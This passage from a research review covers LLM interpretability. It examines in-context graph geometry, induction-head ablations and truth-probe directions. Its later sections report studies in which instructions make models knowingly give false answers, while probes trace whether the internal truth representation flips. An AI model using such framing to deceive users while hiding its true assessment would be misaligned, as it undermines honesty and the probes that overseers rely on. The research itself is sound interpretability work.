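They then used random walks on a 6 by 6 grid of words, with prompts of up to 1,024 tokens. Each prompt contained a test walk of five words, placed within either the first or last 64 tokens. With the long context, the model favoured valid neighbours much more strongly, and the path over the test walk was straighter by 0.75 standard deviations. Over five context lengths, straightening had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores the model gave to valid neighbours, but any two quantities that rise steadily with context would correlate strongly over so few points.

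Except in a control condition, no test walk had appeared earlier in the prompt, and neither had any four-word stretch of one. But the individual steps had appeared. A 6 by 6 grid has only 60 links, so a walk of 1,024 words crosses each about 17 times, and a model could do well by memorizing pairs of adjacent words.

In a harder version, the walk took place on a hidden 4 by 4 grid, where each position stood for four words with related meanings, and the prompt showed one of the four at random. The researchers left out certain word-to-word transitions and tested the model on them. It still favoured the valid words, though less strongly than for transitions it had seen, and the path again straightened with context. Copying exact pairs can't explain this, but copying with some tolerance for similar words might, because the four words at each position came from the same category.

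Straightening followed a different pattern when the prompt consisted of worked examples. In one task, eight pairs of countries and capitals preceded a new country. As the number of examples grew, the path straightened over the fixed formatting between question and answer, but not over the answer itself ($p=0.72$). The analysis included only prompts that the model answered correctly, so better performance doesn't require a straighter path at the answer. On riddles, the path over the answer was one standard deviation less straight after eight examples than after none. Straightening is therefore not a general sign that a model has learned a task from its prompt. The study covered only Gemma-2 and didn't intervene on the geometry to test whether it affects predictions.

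### A hidden rule that reverses

In the grid and weekday tasks, the prompt directly shows how words are related. A model may also have to infer a variable that the text never names. Zeng and Wang (2026) tested this in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* using reversal learning, a task that psychologists use with people and animals.

Each session used four made-up words, such as "baf" and "teq". Each trial presented one of them, the model chose "left" or "right", and the prompt then recorded the correct response and its reward. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct response reversed for all four words without announcement. A model that has learned that one hidden rule governs all four words can switch its answers to the other three after a single error, whereas a model that learns each word separately has to get all four wrong before it recovers.

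Zeng and Wang ran 30 sessions with each of 11 open Llama and Qwen models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They counted a session as showing inference if the model did better than chance on the first new word after the error that revealed each reversal. Only 16.2% of sessions met this standard, and the share rose with model size ($r=0.83$). The share was much higher among 41 human participants, but Zeng and Wang had excluded 17 others whose overall accuracy was below 80%.

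They then trained linear classifiers to identify which rule was in force from the activations just before the model responded. For a stricter test, they fitted this probe on trials with two of the words, froze it, and applied it to trials with other words. They also measured whether a change of rule moves the activations for different words in the same direction. If the change moves "baf" from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and "teq" from $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$, the two movements are parallel and their cosine similarity is 1. If "teq" moves to $(0,2)$ instead, the similarity is 0.

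| Measure of the hidden rule | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the classifier | 78.8% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy on words not used in fitting | 75.4% | 85.0% |
| Parallelism of the movements | 0.407 | 0.495 |

The difference was clearest in the upper third of the layers, where accuracy on new words rose from 81.4% to 91.6%. Classifiers for the identity of the word were about 99% accurate in both groups of sessions, so the groups differed in how the activations represented the rule. But larger models showed inference more often, and the rule was easier to decode from their activations, so model size may account for part of the gap.

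Two training experiments provide better evidence that the geometry and the inference are connected. Fine-tuning the models on other sessions of the task, with new made-up words, raised the share of sessions showing inference from 16.2% to 76.1% and parallelism from 0.481 to 0.638. The other experiment trained the models only to make changes in the rule, the response and the reward each move the activations in a consistent direction, without training them to predict the next token. The share of sessions showing inference rose to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first new word after a reversal rose from 45% to 63%. Applying this training only to the upper layers improved that accuracy by 20.6 points, compared with 4.8 points for the lower layers. The training used labels for which rule was in force, so it may have helped the models partly by teaching them to tell the two rules apart.

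## Whether the model uses the geometry it forms

Park and colleagues infer from their grid result that the model rearranges its activations to match the graph, and that this rearrangement lets it predict valid next words. Their main evidence is that the Dirichlet energy reaches its minimum shortly before accuracy climbs. They also mention a preliminary test in which changing the activations along the principal components affected the predictions. The rival account is that a familiar copying mechanism makes the predictions and produces the grid as a by-product.

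### Copying the pairs in a walk

The mechanism needs two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head attends mostly to the token just before the current one, so it writes a trace of each token's predecessor into the residual stream. In a prompt that begins "apple bird milk", the activation for "bird" contains a trace of "apple". An induction head in a later layer uses these traces. When "apple" appears again, the induction head attends to "bird", because the activation there contains the trace of "apple", and copies "bird" forward as a likely next token.

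Together, the two kinds of head form an induction circuit, for which the usual source is *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). Induction heads emerge during training at the same time as the model's loss drops sharply. Many researchers cite this timing as evidence that the heads underlie in-context learning generally, but Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) question that view in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*.

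Arditi, whose ICLR Blogposts article reproduces the grid, argues that an induction circuit can solve the whole task. Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours, so any successor the circuit copies is a valid next word. If the prompt contains both "apple bird" and "apple house", the model can split its prediction between "bird" and "house" without representing a grid.

To find induction heads and previous-token heads, Arditi gave Llama-3.1-8B sequences of 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 tokens again. A head's induction score was high if, during the repeat, it attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. Its previous-token score was high if it attended to the token immediately before the current one. He ranked all 1,024 heads on both scores, set the outputs of the top heads to zero, and measured the total probability the model gave to valid next words in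 walks of 1,400 tokens. Guessing evenly among the 16 words would give about 0.19.

| Heads set to zero | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA drawing |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads outside both top-32 lists | about 0.85 | not shown |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | not shown |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still there |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | not shown |
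| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

Without the induction heads, accuracy was lower but still rose as the prompt grew. Without the previous-token heads, it levelled off.

When the induction heads were ablated, the grid remained but accuracy fell by more than half, so an intact grid isn't enough for good predictions. It is harder to tell from these ablations whether the grid is necessary, because previous-token heads supply the traces that induction heads need and, on Arditi's account, also produce the grid. Removing previous-token heads would lower accuracy even if the model needed only the traces.

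The ablations do not establish the claim in the conference abstract on ICLR Blogposts that induction circuits can fully explain the model's performance. Ablating the top 32 induction heads still left accuracy at twice chance. Weaker induction heads outside the top 32 might account for the remaining above-chance accuracy, or the model might have another way of solving the task.

### How a grid can arise from mixing neighbours

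Arditi explains the grid by what previous-token heads do to a word's average activation. Each time "bird" appears in a walk, its activation contains something about the word before it, which must be one of its neighbours. Over many occurrences, the walk reaches "bird" from each neighbour about equally often. If $e_i$ is the vector for word $i$ before any mixing and $\mathcal N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, the average is roughly

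$$\tilde e_i = e_i+\frac{1}{|\mathcal N(i)|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)} e_j .$$

Suppose the three words in the chain apple–bird–milk start with unrelated vectors. "Apple" and "milk" each have one neighbour, and "bird" has two, so "bird" receives half of each neighbour's vector.

| Word | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| apple | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| bird | (0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 1, 0.5) |
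| milk | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |

Before mixing, every pair of words is 1.41 apart, so the vectors contain no trace of the chain. Mixing only adds the average of each word's neighbours to its vector. Afterwards, "bird" is 0.71 from each of the other two words, which are still 1.41 apart, so the three points lie on a straight line in the order of the chain, with "bird" exactly in the middle.

Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 coordinates, one for each word on the 4 by 4 grid. PCA showed no pattern before mixing and a clear grid after one round.

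He also looked for mixing in Llama's own activations by plotting each of the last 200 positions of a walk separately. Activations for "math" that came after "plane" lay between the averages for "plane" and "math", and those that came after "egg" lay between the averages for "egg" and "math". If this is all that happens, a single activation records its own word and the one before it, and the grid appears only when many activations are averaged. A grid in the averages would then be weak evidence that the model tracks where words are on the grid.

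Arditi lists several limits to this explanation. A real head multiplies the previous token's vector by $W_OW_V$ before adding it, rather than adding it unchanged. This matrix has too low a rank to copy everything and could transform the vector substantially. A real network also mixes many times, with MLP layers in between.

Arditi also can't fully explain why the grid appears so late, since previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt. The activations themselves must change as the prompt grows, because Park and colleagues averaged over only the latest 50 tokens, which contain about three occurrences of each word whether the prompt is 400 or 1,400 tokens long. Arditi suggests that the theory of Yang and colleagues may explain this more fully. In that theory, a word attends to related words throughout the prompt, so a single activation already averages over more of them when the prompt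 is longer.

### Removing the geometry

Ablating heads changes many things besides the geometry. In a personal blog post, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) instead removed the directions in which the grid lies.

He first compared these directions across prompts. He took the plane of the first two principal components from each of ten walks and measured how far apart the planes were, on a scale where two random planes are about 1.41 apart. The planes were very similar when the same words kept the same places, but barely aligned when those words moved to new places. Neighbour mixing predicts this, because the vectors added to "apple" depend on which words are next to it. It also means that a probe fitted to one layout's grid directions would probably fail on another, even with the same 16 words.

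Ransome then fixed one layout and combined the ten planes into three directions, which captured 93.3% of the variation among them. Removing these directions lowered the model's accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, averaged over ten prompts of 1,500 tokens. Removing three random directions left it at 89.7%.

The model evidently uses something in those three directions, but the random control is weak. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain almost none of an activation, whereas the 16 words differ most along the grid directions. Removing the grid directions makes the words harder to tell apart, which could disrupt an induction circuit because it has to match the current word with its earlier occurrences. Accuracy could therefore fall even if the grid arrangement played no role. A fairer control would remove three directions that separate the words equally well but do not follow the grid.

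Ransome also combined the two kinds of ablation. Zeroing the top 32 "copy heads" reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing the three directions as well reduced it to 20%, close to the 18.8% he gives for guessing. The losses from the two kinds of ablation also seemed to add up when he ablated only the top two heads. He concludes that the geometry accounts for a significant part, but not all, of these heads' contribution, and that something else also helps build the geometry.

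Ransome's accuracies for the copy heads match Arditi's for previous-token heads. But Ransome incorrectly writes that ablating the induction heads in Arditi's experiment destroyed both performance and geometry. The grid survived that ablation, and only the loss of the previous-token heads disrupted it. The difference matters because the induction-head ablation is the one case where accuracy fell but the geometry remained.

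### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that switched between walks on a 4 by 4 grid and on a ring of 16 words. Each 100-token segment came from one graph, and the researchers varied the share of segments from the ring. They argue that a model that infers structure should treat the graphs as competing explanations, whereas a copying circuit should collect word pairs regardless of the graph.

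They fitted a curve to the model's accuracy that included a penalty for complexity. Listing the grid's 24 links takes 96 bits, and listing the ring's 16 takes 64. The fitted penalty was positive, meaning that the model needed more context to adopt the grid. But copying might produce the same delay. A word has up to four successors on the grid and two on the ring, so a head that spreads its attention over all of them gives each a smaller boost on the grid.

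Kowalyshyn and colleagues report that when the two graphs shared 16 words in equal proportions, both graphs appeared in the activations in perpendicular subspaces. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend. However, principal components are perpendicular by construction, so finding two patterns in different components doesn't show that the model keeps two separate structures. Neighbour mixing would also add both sets of neighbours to each word's average, and PCA might then partly separate the two patterns.

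The paper's measurement of the geometry doesn't support the claim that it develops alongside accuracy, so that geometry and behaviour "move together". The measure is a normalised Dirichlet energy, which is lower when neighbours are closer together. It rose from 0.785 at short context to 0.828 at 1,400 tokens, with a reported spread of 0.076, so the alignment was no better with the longer prompt and may have been slightly worse. Both values indicate some structure, since unrelated random vectors on a 16-word ring would score about 1.07.

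They tested the causal question more directly with interventions. They paired grid prompts with ring prompts that ended on the same word, then patched the final activation of the grid prompt into the ring run. They measured how far this moved the model's preference from the ring's valid next words to the grid's. Patching restored 60% of the difference at layer 16, 86% at layer 26 and 99% at layer 30 of 32.

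An activation that late in the network contains most of what the model is about to predict, however the model arrived at the prediction. Kowalyshyn and colleagues therefore looked separately at neighbours whose link to the final word had never appeared in the ring prompt. The patch also favoured these neighbours in the late layers, and the researchers take this as evidence that the patch does more than replay observed pairs.

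But the links were missing only from the prompt that received the patch. The patched activation came from the grid prompt, where a walk of 1,400 words crosses each of the grid's 24 links about 58 times. An induction circuit could have copied the linked pairs during that run, before the researchers saved the activation. To rule this out, they would have to withhold the same links from the grid prompt too.

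Kowalyshyn and colleagues also steered the model with a single direction, the average difference between activations on grid and ring prompts. This moved the preference 9% of the way from ring to grid at the direction's natural size, and 45% at five times that size. Random and label-shuffled directions of the same kind moved it by 2% or less. Neighbours with unseen links were hard to affect at any strength. They conclude that copying and a representation of the graph work side by side. Their results are compatible with this, but the patching and the steering don't rule out copying alone.

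The hidden-grid experiment of Hosseini and colleagues is a better test because it left certain word pairs out of the only prompt the model saw. On these pairs, the model's preference for the valid words was 2.2 standard deviations stronger than early in the prompt, so copying could explain the result only if it worked from similar words as well as identical ones.

Hosseini and colleagues had also made a simpler argument against copying on their ordinary grid. When they placed the test walk itself earlier in the prompt, the scores of valid neighbours changed by only 0.1 standard deviations. But an induction circuit would also produce a small change, because the prompt already contained every step of the walk many times.

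### Encoded but inert

A geometry that supports one prediction may be useless for another. Lepori and colleagues call a representation deployable in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context, and inert if it doesn't, even if a probe can decode it. A representation is flexibly deployable if it is also deployable in contexts other than the one that produced it, such as a later task.

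In one experiment they tested the four open models in which they had found the geometry on the same kind of walk in two formats. The walk was either the start of the model's own reply, which the model continued, or part of the user's message, with an instruction to give the next word. The second format puts several formatting tokens between the end of the walk and the answer. The models reliably gave a valid next word when continuing the walk but struggled when it was in the user's message.

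The geometry was not the cause, since Dirichlet energy and the correlation between distances in the activations and distances on the graph were about equal in the two formats, and slightly better in the user's message. Lepori and colleagues chose prompt lengths at which the geometry was strongest. They also tried a fixed length of 1,500 words (or 1,500 pairs of neighbours, for lines), which was longer for most combinations of model and graph, but it did not help.

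Copying is one possible explanation. An induction head matches the current token with its earlier occurrences. When the model continues a walk that has just reached "apple", the current token is "apple", so the head can match it directly. At the end of a user's message, the current token is a formatting marker, so the model has to retrieve "apple" before it can look up its neighbours.

A second experiment required the model to apply a rule to the layout. The prompt contained the walk, then up to ten examples that each mapped a word to, say, the word two steps below it, and then a new word to map. Lepori and colleagues tried one-step and two-step rules on lines and grids and, on the 5 by 5 grid, a rule combining two steps down with one across. They used 1,000 random assignments of words for each condition.

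The open models did poorly overall, reaching at best about 40% on the 4 by 4 grid for both the one-step and two-step rules. For the one-step rule, this is only a little better than naming a random neighbour from the walk, which scores 33%. That strategy fails on the two-step rule, because the walk never places the two words next to each other, so 40% there indicates some use of the layout.

Several controls narrow down the reason:

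- When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, accuracy was typically much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4 by 4 grid. The models could therefore often infer the rule from examples.
- The words in the rule examples reflected the layout less faithfully than the same words in the walk. The geometry existed in one part of the prompt but had not carried over to the part where the model needed it.
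- Three solved versions of the task before the question did not help, nor did longer walks. These versions used the same layout and the same words as the question.

Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert because the representations have good geometry but the model answers poorly. They did not intervene on the activations. By their definition, an inert representation has no causal role, but a model that used its representations badly would produce the same results.

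The researchers also tested four reasoning models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt stated the layout, which shows they could learn the rule. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, but the scoring did not require them to put any word in its correct place. Hints about the size of the grid and the kind of rule improved accuracy but did not make it perfect.

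These results are based only on the models' outputs, because their activations are not public. A reasoning model can also write the layout into its chain of thought, so success would not show that it had used a geometry in its activations. Gemini 2.5 Flash was sometimes considerably more accurate without its chain of thought, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was less accurate when limited to 128 tokens of reasoning. The findings may not hold for the successors of these 2025 models.

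### Examples from other layouts

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, including Park, got open models to use more of the geometry in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026). They placed complete demonstrations before the question, each with its own walk, rule examples and answer. Unlike the solved versions in Lepori and colleagues' test, each demonstration assigned words to positions differently, so copying an answer from an earlier one would not work.

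The rule was always to move two steps to the right. Given one to 32 demonstrations, three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters became more accurate on all five graphs, though the gains gradually levelled off. Demonstrations on a differently shaped graph also helped.

Matsutani and colleagues then tested whether the demonstrations had improved the geometry. Their probe $W$ reduces a word's average activation $h_u$ to a few coordinates, $z_u=W^\top h_u$, and gives two words $u$ and $v$ the probability

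$$p_{u,v}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\lVert z_u-z_v\rVert^2-\beta}}$$

of being neighbours, where $\beta$ is a fitted threshold. The closer the two words are in these coordinates, the higher the probability. Most of the graphs needed only two coordinates. The probe's AUROC for identifying neighbours barely changed with the number of demonstrations, and neither did the normalised Dirichlet energy. The layout was equally decodable whether the model could apply the rule or not.

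The directions that encoded the layout did change. Probes fitted on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without any, and probes transferred less well as the difference in the number of demonstrations grew. The question and its walk were identical in all these prompts, so context changed the encoding without changing the encoded value. A researcher who used only the frozen probe would wrongly conclude that the layout was missing.

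Matsutani and colleagues also erased the probe's directions from the words of the walk, refitting the probe and erasing again for 20 rounds. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions, with an equal effect on the size of the activations. Compared with the control, the extra drop in the probability of the correct answer from erasing the layout was larger with demonstrations than without, which supports the view that the model had begun to use the layout. Without demonstrations, the model solved few of the problems, so it had less performance to lose from erasing the layout.

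Two other changes help to explain the improvement. With more demonstrations, the layout was better reflected in the representations of the words in the rule examples, where Lepori and colleagues had found it degraded. Attention at the final token also shifted from the rule examples towards the walk in the middle and later layers. But Matsutani and colleagues describe the model's use of the layout as partial, and some of the gain comes from shortcuts such as eliminating candidate answers.

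### A small geometry that many heads read

Induction heads can depend on a geometry, although the dispute over the grid treats the two as rival explanations. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Ministral 3 3B, an open model that accepts images. A typical prompt showed nine images with made-up labels, three each for "Rud", "Baz" and "Gip", then a tenth image for the model to label. The images came from ten collections, including aircraft, flowers and satellite photographs.

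They examined the colon just before each label, where the model has to produce the answer. When they used the whole activation, assigning the new image to the class with the nearest average activation worked hardly better than guessing. They then trained a linear projection, with the model frozen, so that images of the same class would lie in similar directions. After this projection, the same method was about 90% accurate at layer 16, compared with 82.4% for the model itself.

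The projection had 128 dimensions but relied on about ten. The researchers estimated this with the participation ratio,

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the weight of direction $i$ in the comparison between images. Ten equal weights give 10, and one weight much larger than the rest gives about 1. Unlike the grid directions in Ransome's experiment, these directions were the same for every task, although the arrangement of the images within them depended on the prompt.

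Removing the top 15 directions from all tokens at layer 16 lowered the model's accuracy by 12.9 points, while removing 128 random directions lowered it by 1.9. Doubling the activations along the top 15 raised accuracy by 3.9 points. Removing the top 15 only at the colons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. The researchers suggest that later layers can copy the information back from other tokens.

They also tested which heads rely on the geometry. For each head, they found the class whose example images received the most attention from the final colon and checked whether that class was correct.

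| Heads that pick the right class more than 80% of the time | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 14.77% | 1.42% |
| Induction heads | 23.29% | 1.37% |

Here, induction heads are the 5% of heads that attend most to the example labels. These heads became common just after layer 16, once the geometry had formed. The induction circuit therefore seems to use the geometry to find the examples most like the new image, and then copies their label.

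Very few accurate heads remained after the removal, but the model still answered about 69.5% of the questions correctly, against 33% for guessing. A large number of less accurate heads may be enough together, or the model may have other ways to compare images.

General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the loss in accuracy, because the same kind of ablation sometimes helped. Removing the full 128-dimensional projection improved accuracy by 3 to 6.5 points on three of four tasks that asked whether two things matched, such as an image and a description. The similarity between the new image and the earlier examples is irrelevant to the answer in those tasks, but the model apparently still relied on the geometry.

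## How truth directions change with context

A truth direction is a direction in activation space along which true statements score higher than false ones, and a truth probe measures an activation's position along it. Grid layouts and made-up image labels get their meaning entirely from the prompt, but whether a model treats a statement as true depends on both its training and the prompt. The prompt can add evidence to what the model learned in training, contradict it or set up a fiction.

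The main early claims for truth directions date from 2022 to 2024. Burns and colleagues found one without using any labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), searches for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one but are not both 50%. Kenneth Li and colleagues made a model's answers more truthful by shifting its activations along a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark reported that truth probes fitted on one topic or sentence structure worked on others, and that shifting activations along a probe's direction could make a model call a false statement true. Critics replied that some of these probes failed on negated sentences and might be detecting how common a belief is.

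Most of this work used single statements with nothing before them. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a related sentence comes first, such as the premise "Four children are playing in some water" before the hypothesis "The children are wet". It compared the probability that a truth probe gave the hypothesis with and without the premise, in Llama-2 and OLMo models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The probes generally responded to relevant premises, but unrelated premises and strings of random characters often shifted their readings too. Moving a premise's activation along the probe's direction also changed the reading for the hypothesis, so the models seem to use something along that direction when they combine the two sentences.

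### A passage before the statement

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how the difference between true and false completions changes when a passage of text precedes the statement. For each statement, they wrote two prompts telling the model to support it and two telling the model to refute it. One prompt in each pair included a passage about the subject. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, before the model answered. The true completion is the supporting one if the statement is true and the refuting one otherwise.

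For statement $k$ at a given layer, the truth vector is the difference between the two activations,

$$v_k=a_{k,\text{true}}-a_{k,\text{false}},$$

which they calculated once with the passage ($v_{k,c}$) and once without it ($v_{k,nc}$). They then compared the two vectors by their angle and their relative magnitude:

$$\theta_k=\arccos\left(\frac{v_{k,c}\cdot v_{k,nc}}{\lVert v_{k,c}\rVert\,\lVert v_{k,nc}\rVert}\right),\qquad r_k=\frac{\lVert v_{k,c}\rVert^2}{\lVert v_{k,nc}\rVert^2}.$$

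If the vector is $(2,0)$ without the passage and $(2,2)$ with it, the angle is 45° and the relative magnitude is $8/4=2$. The formula squares the lengths, so a relative magnitude of 2 means the distance between the true and false activations grew by 41%.

They averaged both measures over each of eight datasets, which contained between 500 and 1,736 statements. The passages included fact-checks of claims about geography, politics and science, film synopses, and descriptions of companies and bills. Two datasets covered general knowledge, one with passages that agreed with what a language model is likely to have learned and the other with passages that contradicted it. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B.

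The angle followed a similar pattern in all four models. It was close to 90° in the early layers, then fell sharply, starting at about layer 9 in Llama and Mistral and at layers 14 to 16 in the two smaller models. It was lowest near layer 15 in the larger models and between layers 20 and 25 in the smaller ones, but never reached zero. After that it mostly stayed level, though in Llama, Mistral and Qwen it rose again in the late layers for the political claims and for the passages that contradicted the model's knowledge.

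The angle was consistently larger for contradicting passages than for agreeing ones. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that an agreeing passage and the model's stored knowledge support the same answer, whereas a contradicting passage competes with that knowledge into the late layers. That fits the late rise, but they didn't test it by intervening on either source.

Part of the angle comes from having any text at all before the statement. Adarsh and colleagues replaced the relevant passages with five kinds of irrelevant text, from random characters to passages written for other statements, and compared the angles in the final layer. In Llama, passages that contradicted the model's prior knowledge produced angles 13 to 22 degrees larger than irrelevant text did. Passages that agreed with it produced angles ranging from 10 degrees smaller to 2.5 degrees larger than those from irrelevant text.

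In the two smaller models, relevant passages instead stood out mostly by their effect on relative magnitude. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that these models have less room for separate directions because their activations have about half as many coordinates. The four models come from four families, so the effect of size is hard to separate from other differences in how developers built them.

The average relative magnitude in Llama's final layer was between 1.01 and 1.34 on the eight datasets, so the passages increased the distance between true and false activations by at most about 16%. The averages for the other models ranged from 0.85 to 1.26. Averaging ratios also biases the result upward. If the ratio is 2 for one statement and 0.5 for another, the average is 1.25 even though the two changes cancel out.

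A more basic problem is that neither measure depends on which completion is true. Swapping the two labels for a statement reverses both of its vectors but leaves their lengths and the angle between them unchanged. The averages therefore show how a passage changes the difference between being told to support a statement and being told to refute it. That difference may involve truth, but it also involves the instruction and the word the model is about to write.

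The labels do matter in two supplementary experiments. In the first, Adarsh and colleagues trained ordinary probes on the same activations to classify completions as true or false, and these worked best in the middle layers. In the second, they averaged the truth vectors over many statements and steered the models along the average. At the best layer and strength, this reversed nearly all the answers in three of the models, and between 11% and 100% of Qwen's, depending on the dataset. But steering strong enough to reverse an answer may act only on the choice between "Yes" and "No".

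Adarsh and colleagues also limited their analysis to statements for which a model followed the instruction in all four prompts. With an agreeing passage, Llama followed the instruction only 41% of the time.

### Right angles in the early layers

An angle of 90° between two truth directions in the early layers may mean only that the vectors contain little about truth, not that the encoding has changed completely. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly always within 3° of a right angle. Adarsh and colleagues found that their probes were usually inaccurate in the early layers, and they accept that a truth direction may mean little there.

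Truth vectors from two contexts can share a truth component and still be nearly orthogonal. Suppose the first coordinate represents truth, the other two reflect wording, and the truth vectors are $(1,5,0)$ without a passage and $(1,0,5)$ with one. The angle between them is about 88°, yet a probe that reads only the first coordinate works equally well in both contexts. Adarsh and colleagues calculated an angle for each statement before averaging, so the wording of individual prompts could keep the average angle high even if the truth component never changed.

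Probes can label simple statements almost perfectly in early layers, though apparently not by detecting truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. By layer 4, the probes labeled these sentences almost perfectly. On negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false sentences above true ones. This would happen if they detected whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both types of sentence.

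*Represented but misread* reports that in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a truth probe trained on simple statements scored false negated statements higher than true ones, by 1.28 and 1.43 standard deviations respectively. After supervised fine-tuning, a probe trained the same way scored the true ones higher, by 0.69 and 3.05 standard deviations.

Adding an instruction to the prompt can also make the probe direction nearly perpendicular to the original, even if the instruction gives no information about the statement. Poulis and colleagues compared probes fitted on bare statements with probes fitted on the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?". For simple factual statements, the two directions were almost perpendicular, but probes for differently worded instructions were closely aligned with one another. When the bare-statement probes were applied to prompts with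 the question, their performance on the simplest statements dropped sharply only in certain layers, so in the other layers they transferred reasonably well despite the large angle.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, explain why angles between probes can mislead. Activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, fewer than 100 of the 8,192 in their data from Llama-3.3-70B. Two probes can differ greatly along the rest without disagreeing on any example. They therefore weighted the cosine similarity by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

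$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

The corrected cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between kinds of truth, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Adarsh and colleagues compare activation differences rather than probe weights, so the correction doesn't apply directly to their study. Still, the ordinary cosine is a poor guide to whether a probe will keep working, and the only direct way to find out is to run the probe in the new context.

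### Replaying a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with conversations, using Gemma 3 27B and yes-or-no questions with known answers. Generic questions covered the model's identity and basic science, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?". Other questions concerned the topic of a particular conversation. The researchers followed each question with "Yes" and, separately, with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. This let them measure how the model represented both answers, including the one it would not have given.

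They trained a logistic-regression probe on the generic questions to predict whether an answer was factual. To summarise how well it separated the two answers, they calculated a margin. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the factual and non-factual answers, then

$$\text{margin}=\sum_{q}\big[\phi(q,a^+)-\phi(q,a^-)\big].$$

A positive margin means that factual answers score higher overall. The table shows made-up scores for two questions before and after a conversation.

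| | Factual answer | Non-factual answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, before | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Question 2, before | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Question 1, after | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| Question 2, after | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The margin falls from 4 to −2 even though the probe still ranks the answers to question 2 correctly, so a negative margin doesn't mean that every question has reversed. Like the AUROC, the margin doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount, and in one of the conversations below the scores of all the answers did drift towards "non-factual".

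### Opposite day

The first test was a short exchange in which the user announces that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of each real answer. The model then gives two example answers, that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun. After the announcement, the probe separated factual from non-factual answers much less well. After the examples, the margin was negative, meaning that non-factual answers now scored higher along the same fixed direction. The margin also reversed for a probe for ethical answers and for both kinds of probe in Qwen3 14B, though the Qwen results were noisier.

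Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer was appropriate for the model to give. In an ordinary chat the appropriate answer is also the factual one, so the probe could have fit the training examples by learning either property.

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that deceptive instructions change models' answers. When told to assess statements incorrectly, Llama-3.1-8B labelled simple affirmative statements correctly only 10% of the time, compared with 97% under a neutral instruction. Linear probes could predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False" under either instruction. Long and colleagues take this as a sign that the model kept the facts and reversed only its output. But the probes' labels were the instructed answers, so their success shows that the model's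 upcoming answer could be decoded, but not whether the truth could be.

To make the probe robust to opposite day, Lampinen and colleagues refitted it on the generic questions both with and without the opposite-day exchange. The factual answer had the same label in both settings, so the probe could not succeed by detecting the answer the model was supposed to give. They then used this probe on all the longer conversations without refitting it.

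### Consciousness and chakras

One conversation, taken from earlier research, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The researchers gave Gemma both conversations as though it had written them, then tested the probe on questions asked at different points in them.

Throughout both conversations, the margin stayed roughly the same for the generic questions but went from positive to negative for the questions about each conversation's topic. This sign change occurred at nearly every layer after factuality became reliably decodable, about a third of the way through the network. The result was similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close as possible to the original.

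The model's own answers are a separate measurement. The table shows the percentage of questions that Gemma answered correctly.

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not reported |
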